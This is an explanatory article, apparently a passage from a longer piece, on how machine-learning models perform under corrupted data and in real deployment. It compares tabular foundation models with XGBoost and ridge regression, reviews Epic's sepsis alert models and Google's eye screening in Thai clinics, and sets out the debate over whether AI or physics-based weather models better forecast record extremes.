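TabPFN was ahead on average in every test, although its lead was small enough to be chance when values were replaced with ranks. Some corruptions lowered its score slightly more than XGBoost's. Replacing values with ranks, for example, lowered TabPFN's score by 9.8 points and XGBoost's by 9.1. Switching the labels of central rows, the attack aimed at TabPFN's voting, lowered its score by 2.6 points and XGBoost's by 4.6.

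The result for ranks is odd because ranks preserve the order of the values and so should have done a tree method almost no harm. Cube roots also preserve order, and they made no difference to XGBoost. One possible explanation is that the program ranked the labeled rows and the test rows separately. A glucose reading of 160 might then rank 300th among 400 labeled patients but 75th among 100 test patients. A tree that had learned to split at rank 250 would send every test patient the same way. If so, the test resembles a laboratory changing its units after the hospital has built its model, which could realistically happen.

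On a subset of 24 data sets, TabPFN, TabICLv2 and Mitra, another foundation model for tables, had almost the same accuracy on clean data (88.2%, 88.8% and 88.1%), but replacing values with ranks lowered their accuracy by 8.0, 10.1 and 0.4 points respectively. Mitra was hardly affected because it first converts each column to a standard scale based on order. A small neural network trained from scratch started with lower accuracy and lost 4.3 points, finishing at 80.7%, slightly above TabPFN and XGBoost. It lost more than TabPFN under six of the other seven corruptions.

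Arbitrary features of a table can affect foundation models' predictions even when the data are clean. Reordering the columns changed about 2% of TabPFN's predictions, and renumbering the classes changed about 3%. A logistic regression would give the same predictions either way. Biloš and colleagues removed much of the dependence on column order by switching off one set of TabPFN's weights, without reducing accuracy.

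The study's comparison with a linear model gives the critics their best evidence here. In five tests, ridge regression lost at most about half as many points as TabPFN. One of the five was the attack built to leave ridge untouched, so it should not count, but the other four are harder to dismiss. They fit the pattern in Hand's loan data, where the complex model's lead shrank as the customers changed. They don't show that ridge ended up more accurate, since it may have started well behind. Most of the corruptions also damage the training data, as a clerk who enters wrong diagnoses might. This differs from testing a model on a new group of patients with accurate records, where the linear genetic scores were unreliable.

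## Systems in use: sepsis alerts, eye screening and weather forecasts

Researchers choose what to change in a stress test, but nobody controls the changes once a system is in use and people act on its predictions. There is good evidence of how a hospital sepsis alert, an eye-screening system and the newest weather models performed under these conditions. The sepsis alert, which was a logistic regression rather than a deep network, was the clearest failure.

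### A logistic regression in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software covers more than half of American patients, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 to 20 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

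*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. According to NHLBI, a US government research institute, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) while flagging 18% of all patients. That is roughly 6,900 flagged stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of these 843 patients, and only 183 did not get timely antibiotics, so the alert could have helped in about 7% of sepsis cases.

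Part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. To that extent, the published score didn't measure what hospitals wanted to know. The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Across published tests its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation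 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at two o'clock, the model raises its score at three, and the patient meets the formal criteria at five, the model is credited with two hours' warning even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. It was relying on the doctors' suspicions, much as some chest X-ray networks relied on text markers at the edge of the film. A deep network trained on the same inputs and billing codes could have learned to do the same.

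The alert may still have helped some patients. In a randomized trial described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in the hospital. A weak predictor can do this if it prompts staff to recheck a patient they had left waiting. The trial compared the alert with no alert, so it doesn't show that this model was a good choice.

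### The replacement

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses gradient-boosted trees and which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table shows its results with the alert threshold set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

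| Health system | AUC, whole visit | AUC, next 4 hours | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 35 | 20% |

The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and threshold, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

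The differences between sites are still large. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The second column is lower because it measures whether each individual score predicts sepsis in the next four hours, which is harder. For that four-hour window, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis patients from the test.

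By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first. Epic told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that a critical 2026 meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models, and that the paper's call for local validation matches its guidance to customers. The point about first-generation models is a fair defense of the new version, but it doesn't help patients at hospitals that kept the old one.

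### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed a deep network that grades the photographs within minutes. On past pictures from Thailand's national screening program, it caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the program's graders caught 74%. It raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 96% against their 98%.

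Emma Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020). Of 1,838 images from the first six months, the system rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients in a morning. Patients whose images were rejected had to be referred to a specialist, who might be a long journey away, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. Nurses also had to send each image over the internet, and during a two-hour slowdown at one clinic, staff screened 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

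None of this contradicts the test score, because the earlier test used pictures good enough to grade. The network was designed to reject blurred pictures, which is safer than guessing. A logistic regression on the same photographs would have needed the same darkened room and the same connection. The system failed because it did not fit the clinic, a problem no benchmark would have revealed.

Later results are better. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, comparing the network with retina specialists who read the same photographs. The network detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease and the specialists 84.8%, with specificity of about 95% for both. Nearly a third of patients were still referred because of disease, poor vision or ungradable pictures. An immediate result can also matter more than a few points of accuracy, because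 more patients get examined. In an American trial of another company's system, published in 2024, every young person with diabetes who was offered an automated exam during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those told to see an eye doctor.

### Why weather records are a hard test

Conventional weather forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion. The best-known forecasts are from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a single high-resolution forecast called HRES and an ensemble of 50 slightly different runs. AI weather models instead learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They produce a forecast in minutes on one GPU and now usually beat the physics-based programs on average scores, although most still need a physics-based system to estimate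 the current weather from which the forecast starts.

The equations apply at 42 °C just as they do at 38 °C, but a network isn't guaranteed to be accurate at 42 °C in a place where its training data never reached that temperature. Record-breaking weather is therefore a natural test of extrapolation. The time series models that underestimated exponential growth raise the same concern.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) was the first global assessment of how well AI models forecast such extremes. It counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period on which almost all the AI models had trained. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020. Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted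 temperature better than the physics-based model HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all predicted wind better. On the records, HRES beat all three AI models at nearly every lead time.

The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang describes this as an "implicit ceiling" near the most extreme values in the training data. The researchers found the same pattern for 2018 and when they chose cases based on the models' forecasts instead of the observed weather. In a KIT press release (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events.

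### The best single guess is never extreme

All the AI models in that assessment give one number for each place and time. GraphCast's developers trained it to reduce squared error, while those of Pangu-Weather and FuXi used absolute error. Suppose the available information is consistent with a high of 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, each equally likely, and the old record is 41. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 39. Average absolute error is smallest at the median, which here could be any value from 38 to 40. A model that perfectly minimized either error would therefore not predict a record, even though there is a one in four chance of one.

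If we then keep only the days that reached 42, the mean forecast is always 3 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general version. Let $Z$ be the outcome, $\mu$ its mean given everything the forecaster knows, and $u$ the threshold for counting as extreme. Then

$$E[\mu - Z \mid Z>u]=\mu-E[Z\mid Z>u]<0,$$

and raising $u$ can only make the shortfall larger or leave it the same. Errors that grow with the size of the record are therefore what we should expect even from an ideal forecast of the mean, and they are not by themselves evidence of a ceiling.

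This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not fully why HRES had smaller errors on them. A physics-based run that picked one of the four temperatures at random would predict records as often as they occur, a quarter of the time. But on the days that reached 42, its forecasts would still average 39, and their mean squared error would be 14, compared with 9 for the mean forecast. So HRES must have had some other advantage.

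The reference data may be one. Nobody has a perfect measurement of temperature everywhere on Earth, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction. As is usual, Zhang and colleagues checked the main AI models against ERA5 and checked HRES against its own starting estimate, the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues took record-breaking events from 2020, as defined by ERA5, and checked every model's two-day forecasts against both references. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on those events.

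| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, which model scores best depends entirely on the reference. HRES scores best for wind with either reference, so that part of the original finding looks solid. Zhang and colleagues had run a similar check on versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for daily forecasting, and HRES scored best, but they used the HRES analysis as the reference, which favors HRES here.

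### Forecasts that give a range

A probabilistic weather model produces many possible forecasts instead of one average. If 12 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the forecast chance of a new record is 24%. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if not, so lower is better. Here it would be $(0.24-1)^2=0.58$ if the record were broken and $0.24^2=0.06$ if it were not.

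A second score also accounts for severity. It raises every value below the old record to the record, so only the part of the forecast beyond the record counts, and then measures the distance between forecast and outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate it with a forecast centered on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, where the old record is 40 °C. The score is about 0.23 if the temperature reaches 41 °C, 1.45 if it reaches 43 °C, and 0.60 if it stays at or below 40 °C. The last case matters because it penalizes false alarms. If researchers looked only at days when records were broken, a model that predicted extreme weather every day would look excellent.

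Two studies in October 2026 used such scores and reached the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were above all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. Twelve hours before London's record heat of July 19, 2022, every ECMWF forecast was too low, while GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

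Weather services routinely correct the raw physics-based ensemble, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a simple correction with six parameters for each place and forecast range. It shifts the average, adjusts for the season and widens the spread. The correction cut the share of records that the ensemble missed entirely to between 9% and 16%, as good as the AI models, but it made records seem too likely. Only 72 records occurred for every 100 that the corrected probabilities implied, compared with 148 for the raw ensemble and 97 for WeatherNext 2. The correction improved on the raw ensemble's Brier score by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain.

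These results used the HRES analysis as the reference, on which both AI models had received extra training. The HRES analysis has 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models lost their clear lead, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues then tested the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. The two lead times are comparable in this test, and it provides the most persuasive evidence in the study because neither AI model had trained directly on the station readings.

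The study counted records against 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so some of the "records" were probably within the range of that data.

### How far beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided that problem by counting records against 1979–2021. They compared four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a cut-down GenCast) with ECMWF's ensemble for heat, cold and wind in 2022. With ERA5 as the reference, all four did better than ECMWF's on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. Their severity scores for heat were 18% to 34% better at two days and 2% to 10% better at ten days. For cold, they were 34% to 41% better at two days and 9% to 17% better at ten. For wind, three were 16% to 19% better at two days, and GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

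They then looked at records broken by wider margins, measuring each margin in standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in that month's extremes. If the old record was 40 °C and the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, then 43 °C is two standard deviations beyond the record. At that margin, the AI models' lead on heat grew to between 55% and 62%. This appears to be the opposite of what would happen if the models could not forecast far beyond past records.

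The growth comes mostly from the AI models raising fewer false alarms. The data set had only 28 cases of such extreme heat, many of them probably neighboring places in the same heatwave, and ECMWF's ensemble gave such events about eight times more probability than their frequency justified. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's. It did better on the 203 cases of equally extreme cold, where its severity score was about half that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (0.38 against 0.74).

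Switching to the HRES analysis again changed the results. The three models without extra training on that analysis were generally worse than ECMWF's ensemble for heat just beyond the old record, though most of them beat it when heat exceeded the record by more. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that some of the AI advantage under ERA5 may reflect a mismatch, since the records come from the same data the AI models trained on, while ECMWF's ensemble has a slightly different climate. The study's coarse grid also smooths out local peaks, where heat causes much of its damage.

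### What the published literature says

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compared AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. AI models mostly did better on temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models did better on storm intensity. The researchers concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage for events beyond the training data.

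That conclusion conflicts with the October studies less than it appears to. The review left out preprints, including both of those studies. Only a handful of its 73 papers dealt with records, and almost all tests on records used models that give a single forecast instead of a range. Messori and colleagues say that there are few independent evaluations of AI ensembles and that further gains would not surprise them.

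A global weather model may predict an event that is unprecedented in one region much better than one that is unprecedented worldwide. GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest amount in the region's training data. Researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the world. When the same team removed strong tropical cyclones from another model's training data, that model struggled to predict the most powerful ones.

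For heat, the two October studies deserve more weight than the earlier assessment, because they compare like with like and one of them checks forecasts against thermometer readings, though they cover only a single year. For wind and the peak strength of storms, there is still a good case for physics-based forecasts. Messori and colleagues found the most consistent gains where forecasters combined machine learning with physics-based forecasting, usually by training a model to correct the physics-based output.

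### Running two models on the same cases

Observing a system in use can reveal effects that held-out data don't contain, such as a nurse steering patients away from a screening program. It rarely shows whether a different model would have done better, because usually only one is running.

Weather forecasting models are unusually easy to compare, because they all predict the same weather and their forecasts don't change it. Researchers can compare as many models as they like, even years later, if the forecasts have been archived. Eye screening allowed a similar comparison, since Thai specialists graded the same photographs as the network. The sepsis study came close, because the hospitals kept calculating the old model's scores in the background after the new model took over the alerts.

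That comparison may have slightly favored the new model. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, so a doubtful case gets counted as sepsis and the alert is scored as correct. Only the new model could benefit from this, because nobody saw the old one's scores. The effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. The new model also had local tuning and a revised design, so the comparison doesn't establish that it did better because it used trees instead of regression.

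Wong and colleagues note that other sepsis models, including a deep learning system called COMPOSER, have had higher reported accuracy than Epic's tree-based model, but on different patients. A hospital that uses Epic's model could compare them on its own patients by running another model for a few months without showing its alerts to staff.
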